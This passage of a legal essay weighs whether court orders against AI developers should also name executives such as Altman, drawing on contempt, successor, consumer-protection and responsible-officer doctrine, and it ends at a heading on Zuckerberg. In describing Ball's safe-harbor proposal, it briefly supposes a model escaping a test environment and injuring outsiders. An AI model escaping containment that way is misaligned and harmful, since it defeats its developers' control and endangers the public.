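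It is unclear whether naming Altman contributed to this. Doe's lawyers use "OpenAI" to mean all five defendants, including Altman, and their factual allegations do not attribute the restoration of the user's account or the handling of her report to him. On those facts, an order against the companies would have protected her equally well. A supporter of personal orders could still cite August 2025, when OpenAI banned a user, confirmed the ban and lifted it a day later, and Doe had no way to learn who had decided. An order against a responsible individual would establish who must prevent another reversal. For a decision about a single account, the head of the safety team would be a more sensible choice than the chief executive.

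## The case that an order against the company is enough

Critics of personal orders see little reason to sue a developer's chief executive, because the company has no immunity to get around. A court can order the company to stop, and that order already applies to the people who run it.

English law once shielded companies in a roughly similar way. According to an old report, Lord Chief Justice Holt held that prosecutors could not indict a corporation but could indict its members, and Blackstone's *Commentaries* gave the same rule. Punishing a company's crime therefore meant charging a person. The US Supreme Court rejected this view in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a year after *Ex parte Young*. It quoted a treatise explaining that a corporation acts through its officers and agents, so their purposes and intentions are also the corporation's. Companies were already open to civil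 suits, so after 1909 both plaintiffs and prosecutors could proceed against them directly, without a legal fiction.

### Who has to obey

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, lists the people whom a federal injunction binds, provided they have actual notice of it:

- the parties to the case;
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys;
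- anyone else "in active concert or participation" with those people.

A chief executive is an officer, so an injunction against the company binds the executive without naming them.

Florida's rule matters more for the suit against OpenAI because the case is back in state court. Rule 1.610(c), in The Florida Bar's *Florida Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025), covers nearly the same people. According to a 1980 committee note, listing them did "not change existing law". If the Highlands County court enjoined only the OpenAI companies, Altman would have to obey as soon as he learned of the injunction.

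California reached the same result through case law. In the California Supreme Court's *Katenkamp v. Superior Court* (1940), owners of beach property had won an order requiring the Union Realty Company to remove two groins, barriers that were causing the sea to erode their beach. Before the trial court ruled, the company had transferred all its property to its only shareholder, William Knapp, and it later dissolved. Knapp left the groins in place and argued that he had never been a party to the case. The justices held that the injunction bound him anyway, because an order against a company covers everyone who acts for the company and knows of the order, even if it names only the company.

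The leading federal authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilson v. United States* (1911). A grand jury was investigating Christopher Wilson, president of the United Wireless Telegraph Company, for fraud. It subpoenaed the company's letter books, addressing the subpoena to the company alone. Wilson had the books and refused to hand them over, even after a majority of the directors passed a resolution demanding them. A judge committed him to custody until he complied.

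The Supreme Court has explained that a command to a company is "in effect a command to those who are officially responsible" for its affairs. Executives who know of the command violate it if they prevent the company from complying or fail to take the steps within their power to make it comply. A chief executive who knew of an order to withdraw an AI system therefore could not lawfully ignore it and let the company's engineers keep the system running.

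*Wilson* was an easy case because one man physically held the books. An AI deployment usually depends on several people. A chief executive who tried to shut a system down but lost a board vote would have a good defense to contempt, although the directors who voted to keep it running might not.

A company might also try to escape an order by passing its business to someone else. The National Labor Relations Board used to address its orders to an employer's "successors and assigns", meaning whoever takes over its business or property. When one employer objected to the phrase, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court allowed it in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945), but held that it could not extend an order beyond the people Rule 65 already covers. Whether a successor is in contempt depends on "an appraisal of his relations and behavior". A firm that helps the original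 company evade an order can be in contempt, but a court may not punish people who act independently and whose rights have not been decided. Anyone unsure whether an order applies to them can ask the court to clarify it.

Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone dissented, with two colleagues. He thought the phrase threatened people the court had no authority over and would deter them from buying the employer's business even when they could do so lawfully. An order that claimed to bind every future owner of an AI model could have the same effect.

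### Holding an unnamed executive in contempt

Suppose a court orders a developer to keep minors off its chatbot. The order names only the company, and minors continue to use the service. A plaintiff who wants the court to hold the chief executive in contempt would go through the following steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the order binds the executive. While the executive is in office, Rule 65(d)(2) or its state equivalent settles this.
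2. The plaintiff shows that the executive had actual notice of the order. The safest method is to deliver a copy in person. In Wilson's case, the president, the secretary and two directors all received the subpoena.
3. The plaintiff proves the violation. The Seventh Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Chicago, requires clear and convincing evidence of an unambiguous command and a significant breach. A few teenagers who lied about their age would probably not be enough, but a decision to switch off age checks would be.
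4. The plaintiff shows that the executive did not make a "reasonable and diligent effort to comply". An executive who told the staff to block minors and checked that they did so has a defense. An executive who read the order and did nothing does not.
5. The court chooses a sanction. In civil contempt, which aims to secure compliance, it can also make the executive pay for the plaintiff's losses. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and the prosecution must also prove that the violation was willful.

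Naming the executive in the original lawsuit would simplify only the first step of what the plaintiff must prove, and that step is already easy while the executive remains in office.

The fairness argument for naming the executive has some force because, as the Seventh Circuit noted, a person accused of contempt usually cannot argue that the original injunction was wrong. Only the company can make that argument in time. This is normally acceptable for a chief executive, whose own team instructs the company's lawyers, but less so for an engineer who had no say in the defense.

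### When the chief executive leaves

An injunction against a company binds its officers only in their role as officers, and generally stops binding them when they leave. This is the best argument for personal orders, although judges have found ways to deal with the more obvious evasions.

One such case is the Federal Circuit's *Additive Controls & Measurement Systems, Inc. v. Flowdata, Inc.* (1998). A court had ordered AdCon to stop selling a flowmeter that infringed Flowdata's patent. The order did not name AdCon's president, Galen Cotton, who resigned and sold a slightly altered meter through new companies. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding against him because he was "legally identified" with AdCon, which meant the injunction bound him as fully as if it had named him. He had always owned at least 90 percent of the company's stock, had been its president throughout the lawsuit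 and had represented its interests in court.

The court reversed the contempt finding against Jack Harshman, who had drawn the engineering plans for the new meter in return for a 10 percent share in one of the new companies. Harshman had no relationship with AdCon, and the law requires more proof against outsiders, who are in contempt only if they know of the injunction and know that their acts violate it.

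The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Diana Robinson* (2023) shows a risk of relying on an order against the company. In 2017, the stun-gun maker TASER obtained an injunction against a Florida competitor, Phazzer Electronics, and its officers and employees. Steven Abboud ran Phazzer, although relatives owned it on paper. After a judge held him and the company in contempt in 2018, Phazzer shut down, and Abboud persuaded an acquaintance to start Phazzer-USA. Robinson, a former Phazzer employee, helped the new company order banned products from the manufacturer in Taiwan. TASER learned of the sales in 2019, after Phazzer-USA sent an unsolicited email to a consultant for one of TASER's contractors.

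A trial judge convicted Robinson of criminal contempt and sentenced her to three weeks in prison, but the appeals court vacated the conviction. Robinson no longer worked for Phazzer Electronics. The company had stopped operating, so she could not have helped it break the injunction. The trial judge had not found that she was in "privity" with Phazzer, meaning so closely connected to it that the injunction should bind her too. She might have been guilty of helping someone else who was in privity with Phazzer, but the prosecution had not argued this in time.

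The court's reasoning does not rule out punishing a person in Abboud's position, but the prosecution would have to prove how much control that person had over the old company and its defense. If TASER had named Abboud as a defendant and won an injunction against him personally, his resignation would not have mattered.

The test for privity is demanding. In 1966, a court enjoined a religious organization in a lawsuit the organization itself had brought, and the organization dissolved later that year. Decades afterward, opponents tried to have Franklin Schlatter and others held in contempt. Schlatter had been a founding board member and belonged to the board that voted to bring the lawsuit, but the Seventh Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the injunction did not bind him or the others.

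These cases help answer a question that could easily arise with AI. Suppose that, after the order about minors, the developer's chief executive resigns, starts a new firm and launches the same chatbot for teenagers under another name. The old company still exists and obeys the order.

| | If the lawsuit named only the developer | If the order also named the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Must obey | Must obey |
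| The former chief executive | Must obey only if legally identified with the developer, or if helping it or a successor evade the order | Must obey in any job |
| The new firm, if the developer supplied the model to keep the service going | Must obey once it knows of the order | Must obey once it knows of the order |
| The new firm, if it obtained the system independently | Probably free to launch | May not knowingly help the former chief executive break the order |
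| Engineers who moved to the new firm | Must obey only if they knowingly help someone whom the order binds | May not knowingly help the former chief executive break the order |

The result in the middle column is hard to predict for the former chief executive. A founder who controlled the developer and directed its defense would resemble Cotton. But large AI developers have outside investors and boards that can dismiss the chief executive, so few of their leaders have as much control as an owner of 90 percent of the stock. A judge might well conclude that the former chief executive had acted independently. The plaintiff would then have to sue again while teenagers used the new service.

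Naming the chief executive solves this problem only if the order also covers the same system under any name. An order about "the company's chatbot" would not cover a new firm's product, even if it named the executive. The plaintiff would also have to prove that the executive was personally responsible for the original violation. A plaintiff who sees signs that the chief executive is about to leave has good reason to name the executive. Without such signs, doing so is a precaution against a departure that may never happen.

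### Affiliates, bankruptcy and arbitration

A business can also move to another company while the same person stays in charge. In *Panther Pumps Equipment Company Inc v. Hydrocraft Inc*, a man named Beck shipped eleven tons of sprayer parts, nearly everything Hydrocraft owned, to another company he controlled. He then formed a third company with himself as president and only shareholder. The Seventh Circuit later cited the case as an example of the rule that an injunction binds an enjoined company's successors. An AI model is much easier to move than sprayer parts, because the company only has to copy files.

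Suing the whole group, as Florida did, reduces this risk. A company formed afterward would still be bound by the order if it knew of the order and continued the same business. Naming the chief executive means the plaintiff does not have to prove this connection each time, but the gain is modest.

Bankruptcy is a stronger reason to name a person. When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay pauses most lawsuits against it. The stay usually doesn't protect officers who haven't filed for bankruptcy themselves, so a private plaintiff who has sued an officer can often continue that case. Judges sometimes extend the stay to officers when the company would have to pay their costs. State attorneys general have less need to name an officer, because the stay doesn't stop a government from enforcing its regulatory laws, though it does stop the government from collecting money.

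Individuals can go bankrupt too. In *ClearOne Communications v. Chiang et al* (2009), in the federal district court in Utah, several defendants faced jail unless they complied by a deadline. The judge's second order to explain why they were not in contempt did not apply to Donald Bowers personally, because he had filed for bankruptcy and the bankruptcy stay was still in force. A plaintiff who had sued only Bowers would have had to wait.

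Arbitration is a weaker reason to sue an executive. Many technology companies' terms require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and a user might hope to avoid this by suing the chief executive, who never signed the terms. This often fails because many courts let officers rely on the company's arbitration clause when the claim concerns their work for the company. The plaintiffs most likely to seek an injunction may not face the problem. A state attorney general has not accepted the user terms, and neither has a person harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot, unless that person also has an account. In California, an arbitration clause must also leave consumers some forum in which to seek an injunction for the benefit of the general public.

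### What it costs to name an executive

The plaintiff must show separately that the court has power over each defendant. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to people in Florida, so it would struggle to deny that a Florida court can hear a case about that service. Altman lives in California and could argue that he made his decisions there on the company's behalf. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument from the Texas-based chief executive of a convenience-store company. This defense does not cover fraud or other intentional misconduct, which is one reason Florida's allegations of deliberate deception matter. But the state may have to defend those allegations before a judge considers an injunction against Altman.

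A personal defendant also makes the case slower and more expensive. The executive may hire separate lawyers, ask the court to dismiss the claims and object to questioning. In Florida, a private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction must post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrongful. A second defendant could make that bond larger. The Florida Bar rules let a judge excuse the state from posting one.

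The executive will probably not pay the legal costs or damages personally. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, lets a company advance an officer's legal costs. The company can also cover a judgment in an outsider's suit if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. Directors' and officers' insurance usually covers defense costs and damages too, although policies commonly exclude fines and deliberate wrongdoing established by a final court ruling.

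A company's payments on an executive's behalf, which lawyers call indemnification, remove much of the financial pressure that personal claims are supposed to create. Indemnification doesn't remove the risk of jail for contempt, but a chief executive already faces that risk under an order against the company, even without being named. Critics of personal orders are right that an order against the company is enough in the ordinary case, where the company keeps operating and the same person keeps running it. The extra expense of a personal order is easier to justify when one person controls several companies, or when the company seems likely to go bankrupt or the executive seems likely to leave.

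### The closest equivalent in company law

The company-law doctrine of ultra vires resembles the stripping fiction. In *Wilson*, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier decision's statement that a corporation holds its privileges "subject to the laws of the State and the limitations of its charter". An act outside those limits is ultra vires, or beyond the company's powers. Delaware allows companies to form only for lawful business. One could therefore argue that no company can authorize an unlawful deployment, and that an executive who orders one acts alone, as Young supposedly did when he enforced a void statute.

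Arguing that the executive acted without the company's authority could work against the plaintiff, because the company could then try to deny that the deployment was its own act. A plaintiff usually wants both the company and the executive held responsible.

Section 124 of Delaware's corporation statute also closes most of this route. Under that section, an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it, and a lack of power can matter only in three kinds of case:

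- A shareholder can sue the company for an injunction against the unauthorized act.
- The company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can claim losses from the officers or directors responsible.
- Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve the company or to stop it from carrying on unauthorized business.

Neither a chatbot user nor Florida's attorney general could bring any of these cases. The section also reverses the arrangement in *Ex parte Young*, because the injunction is against the company and the individual officer faces only a claim for money.

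Shareholders have another possible claim when managers knowingly break the law. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders accused the company's directors of tolerating violations of mine-safety law. In a 2011 decision in the case, Delaware judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". He explained that directors are disloyal to a company if they knowingly make it break the law for profit, even if they believe this will benefit the shareholders.

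The shareholders asked Strine to stop Massey's merger with another coal company, partly because they feared losing their claims against the directors. He refused, although he thought those claims were strong enough to proceed. The merger went ahead, and another Delaware judge later dismissed the former shareholders' case because they no longer had the right to sue on Massey's behalf. Strine's decision is good authority for the duty not to break the law knowingly, but he did not order anyone to stop mining.

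A shareholder suit over an unlawful AI deployment would be similar in form to the railroad shareholders' suit that led to *Ex parte Young*. In both, shareholders sue because they disagree with the managers about how the company should respond to a law, and the resulting order could bind the company and its officers. But the AI developer's shareholders would want their company to obey the law, which is the opposite of what the railroad's shareholders wanted.

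The shareholders' motives also make this an unreliable way to protect the public. The railroad's shareholders stood to gain from higher fares, but an AI developer's shareholders may profit from the deployment they would be suing to stop. Shareholders would have to show that the managers knew the deployment was unlawful, which is difficult when courts have not yet decided how an older statute applies to a chatbot. Delaware's attorney general does not need to own shares and would face fewer constraints under section 124, but an injunction under that section would also be against the company.

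## The case for leaving deployment limits to legislatures

Some people think legislatures, rather than judges, should decide whether an AI deployment has to stop. In their view, choosing which AI systems the public may use involves trade-offs for the whole country, and a lawsuit is a poor way to make them. Supporters and critics of personal orders disagree about whom to sue, but both assume that a judge should make the decision.

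### Why judges may be the wrong people to decide

A judge hears one dispute, between the parties in court. In Florida's case, the judge will hear about teenagers whom ChatGPT allegedly harmed and about what an order would cost OpenAI. Nobody has to speak for the students who use the chatbot for homework. The judge has no technical staff and relies mainly on experts the two sides pay. A legislature can hold hearings, ask agencies for studies and amend a law that works badly.

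In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that weighing one group's interests against everyone else's is a political task for legislatures. If lawsuits set the rules for the most advanced AI, he writes, judges and juries "with no particular expertise on the topic" would probably write the first real standards, and the facts of whichever cases came up first would determine what those standards covered. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

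Ball is writing about tort suits, in which plaintiffs usually seek money for wrongs such as negligence. Some of his criticism therefore doesn't apply to injunctions. Judges normally decide on injunctions without a jury, and his complaint that courts award very different sums for similar injuries is irrelevant because an injunction awards no money. But his worry about a single bad ruling applies more strongly to injunctions. A company that has to pay damages can keep its product on the market, whereas an injunction may force it to withdraw the product within days.

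Courts in different states could also issue conflicting orders. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that some might see state-by-state liability as an obstacle to national AI policy. He quotes a March 2026 White House framework that warns of a "fragmented patchwork of state regulations".

This is less of a problem for deployment than for development. If one state's order is stricter than another's, a company can obey the stricter one everywhere or offer different versions of its product. The law professor Olivier Sylvain (2025) argues in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court* that geofencing, which adjusts a service to the user's location, has greatly reduced the burden that state AI laws place on business in other states. But a developer cannot train a model for only some states, so Florida's request to halt the development of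 new models would come much closer to national policymaking than its request to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.

However, courts restrained dangerous businesses long before regulators existed. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), decided a year before *Ex parte Young*, Georgia complained that fumes from two copper companies in Tennessee were destroying its forests and crops. The Supreme Court ruled for Georgia. In 1915 the justices limited how much sulfur one of the companies could release each day and appointed a scientist from Vanderbilt University to inspect its works. Courts can evidently appoint experts when they lack expertise themselves. But the process took eight years, and the risks of a chatbot are much harder to measure than sulfur.

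### Ball's alternative

Ball does not want a single government regulator either. He expects that professions threatened by AI would lobby it to obstruct the technology. His proposal would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private standard-setting bodies.
2. A developer may choose to join one of these bodies, which audits it about once a year and certifies that it meets the body's safety and security standards.
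3. The certified developer receives a "safe harbor", which protects it from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. A private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the rules. The commission can revoke a negligent body's license, and every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

The last rule gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

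Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may be liable if a badly maintained power line starts a fire, but not for what its customers do with the electricity. He argues that because people will use AI for almost everything, no developer could afford to pay for all the misuse. The comparison is imperfect because a phone company does not take part in its customers' conversations, whereas Florida alleges that ChatGPT did so before the Florida State University shooting.

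The safe harbor would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test environment and injures outsiders. People could still sue under statutes, including consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. Ball argues that the protection should match the supervision. The private bodies would focus on physical injury and property loss, so developers would be protected only from the tort claims that usually deal with those harms.

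Applied to Florida's lawsuit, and assuming that OpenAI had a certificate, the proposal would have roughly these effects:

| Florida's claim | Would Ball's safe harbor block it? |
|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices (Counts I–IV) | No, because these claims rest on a statute |
| Negligence, defective design and failure to warn (Counts V, VII and VIII) | Yes, where a user harmed someone else; less clear where users harmed themselves |
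| Gross negligence (Count VI) | No |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation (Count IX) | No, if Florida proves deceit |
| Public nuisance (Count X) | Perhaps in part, because nuisance is a tort but Florida also relies on its nuisance statutes |

Florida's requests for injunctions depend on the consumer-protection and nuisance claims, so most of their legal basis would survive. Jane Doe would lose more, because her negligence claim concerned another person's misuse of ChatGPT. She would have had to prove gross negligence or rely on California's Unfair Competition Law if OpenAI had been certified.

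Ball also accepts that tort law has a useful role in the deployment and use of AI. He mainly objects to letting it govern development. His paper is a good argument for having legislatures set general safety standards, but it gives little support for preventing judges from intervening in a particular unlawful deployment.

### When Congress has already chosen a regulator

*American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) is the leading example of a court leaving an industry-wide limit to a regulator. Eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued four private power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, arguing that their carbon dioxide emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law, the rules that federal judges develop without a statute. The plaintiffs wanted a judge to cap each defendant's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

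The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that an expert agency was better equipped for the task than "individual district judges issuing ad hoc, case-by-case injunctions". The same is true of AI, because judges in those cases cannot commission scientific studies or invite the public to comment on a proposed rule either.

The holding, however, depended on the Clean Air Act. Congress had authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, and the justices concluded that judges therefore could not set limits of their own. Gerrard, a climate-law scholar at Columbia, wrote soon afterward that the decision was "based entirely on displacement of federal common law". The EPA had not yet set any limits, but the Court thought it was enough that Congress had given the agency that authority. The states could still ask the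 EPA for a rule and go to court if it refused.

People who want to limit an AI system have no equivalent route, because Congress has not given any agency comparable authority over AI models in general. If a court deferred to a regulator without authority, nobody would decide whether the deployment could continue. Industry also has reason to worry about regulators lacking authority. The Trump administration has repealed the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, on which much of the agency's climate regulation depended. According to Legal Planet's *The Overlooked Precedent Supporting EPA Regulation of Greenhouse Gases* (2026), companies are unenthusiastic about the repeal because it would undermine the holding in *American Electric Power*.

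The 2011 decision also left open whether the Clean Air Act blocks state-law claims, the kind Florida and Jane Doe have brought. As Legal Planet explains in a guide to a pending climate case, Congress displaces federal common law merely by addressing a subject, but it must show a clear intention to override state law.

In *Suncor v. Boulder*, now pending before the US Supreme Court, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want oil companies to help pay for the effects of climate change. The companies argue that federal law bars the suit. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that several justices at the October 5 hearing were skeptical of the companies' broadest theory. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text or precedent supported it, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed to a "wall of precedents" limiting the states' role in disputes over interstate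 pollution. The Court may also decide that the case reached it too early.

Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, warns in the guide that a broad ruling for the oil companies could become a template for cases about other widespread harms that cross state borders. AI developers would surely cite such a ruling. Camacho also argues, in support of Boulder, that damages are not regulation because they do not set a binding standard of conduct. That argument would not help a plaintiff who wants to stop a deployment, because an injunction tells a company what it may do and is therefore closer to regulation. Florida's request for an order against misleading safety claims is in a better position because, according to Camacho, no federal statute has ever overridden a state deception claim.

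### Waiting for Congress

At the end of 2026, federal limits on AI are largely voluntary. President Donald Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves but has also said he is open to more guardrails (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bloomberg reported in November that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary September accord, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is not an act of Congress, so it does not displace lawsuits the way the Clean Air Act did.

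Congress has not regulated AI either, but Democrats, who won control of it in the November elections, stress the need for rules. Trump could veto a bill, so a federal statute may still be years away. Sylvain wants Congress to legislate, but he argues that while it does nothing, blocking the states would take away consumers' last practical means of holding AI companies responsible. On this view, a court order fills the gap until lawmakers act, when they can replace it with a general rule.

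That argument works best for a narrow, temporary order, like the account ban Jane Doe requested. It is less convincing for the suit that four nonprofit groups filed in San Francisco on November 12. As Swenson reports, the groups asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. The freeze would last until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* (2026). A judge would have to decide which guardrails were good enough for an entire industry, which is very close to what the Supreme Court declined to do for power plants.

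Developers could instead slow down together, but this also carries a legal risk. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI progress. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to a slowdown that makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

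The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Most of the evidence Huamani describes is public statements, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies made an agreement rather than merely shared an opinion.

The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had suggested a narrow government waiver for some safety discussions, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

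The dispute strengthens the case for legislation, because a statute can slow every developer at once without an agreement among them. An injunction doesn't require an agreement either, but if it bound only OpenAI, its competitors could continue.

### The additional risk of naming executives

Most of these objections apply equally to injunctions against companies and injunctions against executives such as Altman. The San Francisco groups sued companies, and Swenson mentions no executives among the defendants, but a judge hearing their case would face the same problems of expertise, national costs and conflicting orders.

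The objection specific to suing individuals is that the threat of a lawsuit may make executives too cautious. Executives may be sued for approving a harmful system but rarely for delaying a useful one, although the subscribers' lawsuit shows that companies can also be sued over delay.

History gives this worry some support. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, fear of tort liability made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for makers of vaccines and airplanes, among others. In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors personally liable for approving a merger too hastily. The next year, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to protect their directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. The protection did not cover injunctions, which suggests that lawmakers were mainly worried about money.

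An injunction that specifies exactly what an executive must avoid should cause less overcaution than a threat of damages. An order not to collect data from children under 13 without parental consent gives an executive little reason to delay anything else. Florida's proposed ban on offering products "without adequate safety testing" is vaguer and could lead an executive to hold back a useful model for months. Much of this pressure exists even when the plaintiff names no executive as a defendant, because an order against the company already exposes its officers to contempt.

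Executives who moved elsewhere would still be bound by an order already issued against them personally. A company could withdraw its service from Florida, which would end the deployment there but also take the product away from Floridians it had not harmed. The more realistic risk is that capable people refuse the top job, or that a company gives the title to someone with little power over deployments.

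## When an executive is personally responsible for a deployment

The Supreme Court held that Edward Young could be enjoined because his office gave him the power to enforce Minnesota's railroad rates and he was about to use it. He had not set the rates, and the Court did not ask whether he was to blame for them. If he had left office, the case could have continued against his successor, as happened in *Edelman*. Under a federal procedural rule, the successor now replaces the official automatically.

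Courts treat private executives differently, usually asking what the individual did. A title is rarely enough to make an executive personally responsible. A chief executive appointed the day after an unlawful release would not yet have done anything wrong. A plaintiff who had sued the previous chief executive could not simply substitute the new one, although the new one would have to obey any order against the company.

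How much an executive must have done depends on the law behind the claim. Tort law generally requires the most personal involvement. Under consumer-protection law, authority over an unlawful practice can be enough for an injunction. Under a few public-welfare statutes, an officer can commit a crime by failing to prevent someone else's violation.

### Tort law: taking part in the wrong

The participation rule makes officers liable for wrongs they personally commit, direct or approve, but not merely because the company is liable. In *White v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), a Florida appeals court explained that the plaintiff suing a store manager must show personal fault, not just general responsibility for running part of the business.

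An executive who orders a wrongful act counts as taking part in it. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman whose condominium had been burgled installed extra outdoor lights. The association's board ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her the night she complied. California's Supreme Court let her sue the individual directors for negligence because she alleged that they knew about the danger and gave the order anyway.

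The California court also accepted that an officer can be liable for carelessly failing to act when they knew, or had good reason to know, that something under their control could injure the plaintiff. An executive who reads reports that a chatbot is coaching teenagers in self-harm and leaves it running could be liable, even if they did not design or approve the chatbot. It would be much harder to hold an executive liable if they never saw the reports.

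### Consumer-protection law: having control

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can obtain an injunction against an individual more easily. The usual test comes from *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a case about companies that sold vacation vouchers by telephone. Once the FTC has proved that the company broke the law, it must show that the individual took part directly in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it.

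To make the individual pay, the FTC must also prove knowledge. It can show that the individual knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected a fraud and deliberately avoided finding out.

The difference makes sense because an injunction is meant to stop a practice, not to punish anyone for the past. The judge therefore needs a person who can stop it, whether or not that person is to blame. In this respect, the authority-to-control test is the closest private equivalent of Peckham's requirement that an official have "some connection" with enforcement.

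A job title can also matter more here than in tort. In *FTC v. Publishing Clearing House* (1997), the president of a telemarketing company said she had only done clerical work, but a federal appeals court held her liable, partly because her position as president and her authority to sign documents showed that she had control. Judges are less likely to draw that conclusion about one of many senior officers at a large AI developer.

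The FTC has used this approach against a technology executive. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol-delivery service, the FTC accused its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of failing to put a senior executive in charge of security. A settlement that became final in 2023 requires Rellas to set up a security program at any sizable data-collecting business he later runs. Rellas agreed to the order, so no judge ruled on the FTC's case against him. But the settlement shows that an order can bind an executive at a new employer because of something he failed to do.

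Under FDUTPA, the consumer-protection statute in Florida's suit against OpenAI, an individual is liable if they took part directly in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it. Florida courts take this test from federal law. FDUTPA requires them to give "great weight" to federal decisions about the FTC Act, and a Florida appeals court applied the test in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008). In *Aboujaoude v. Poinciana Development* (2007), a federal judge in Florida mentioned only direct participation, and some judges still use that narrower wording. The Highlands County court should follow *KC Leisure* unless its own appeals court has held otherwise.

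The test does not appear to change when the attorney general is the plaintiff. FDUTPA allows both the state and private plaintiffs to seek an injunction against a person who has violated the statute or is likely to. Federal judges have applied the same test to individuals in cases that the FTC and Florida's attorney general brought jointly. Unlike private plaintiffs, the attorney general can also seek civil penalties, which require proof that the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

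Florida may be able to get an injunction against Altman under FDUTPA with evidence that he could have stopped the alleged practices, even if it cannot prove that he overruled OpenAI's safety staff. Public nuisance is a tort, so for that claim the state would probably have to prove that he took part in the practices.

### Public-welfare statutes: failing to prevent a violation

The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with a small drug company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own labels. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The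 majority held that the federal food and drug statute covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to tell him. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. The inspectors later returned and found rodents again. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

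The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Delegating the work to a normally reliable employee did not help Park, because he had already been warned that the system was failing.

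A chief executive who learns that a chatbot is dangerous and leaves the repair to a subordinate would be in much the same position. But the doctrine depends on particular statutes. The food and drug law makes certain shipments a crime even if no one intended to break the law, and the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act expressly mention responsible corporate officers. Some courts have also used the doctrine to impose civil penalties. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a California appeals court applied it to two officers of a company whose underground gasoline tank had leaked.

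Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI models in general, and a judge is unlikely to read one into a consumer-protection law. Medical AI is an exception because the food and drug statute covers medical devices, including some software, and allows injunctions. The government often names senior executives as well as the company when it seeks an injunction. A personal order against a chief executive over an AI system that diagnoses disease would therefore be fairly conventional.

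### Claims against technology executives

Most recent claims against technology executives have relied on tort law or on statutes with similar rules. The rulings so far have come before trial, when judges consider whether the plaintiff has alleged enough for the case to proceed and whether the court has power over the defendant.

#### Mark Zuckerberg

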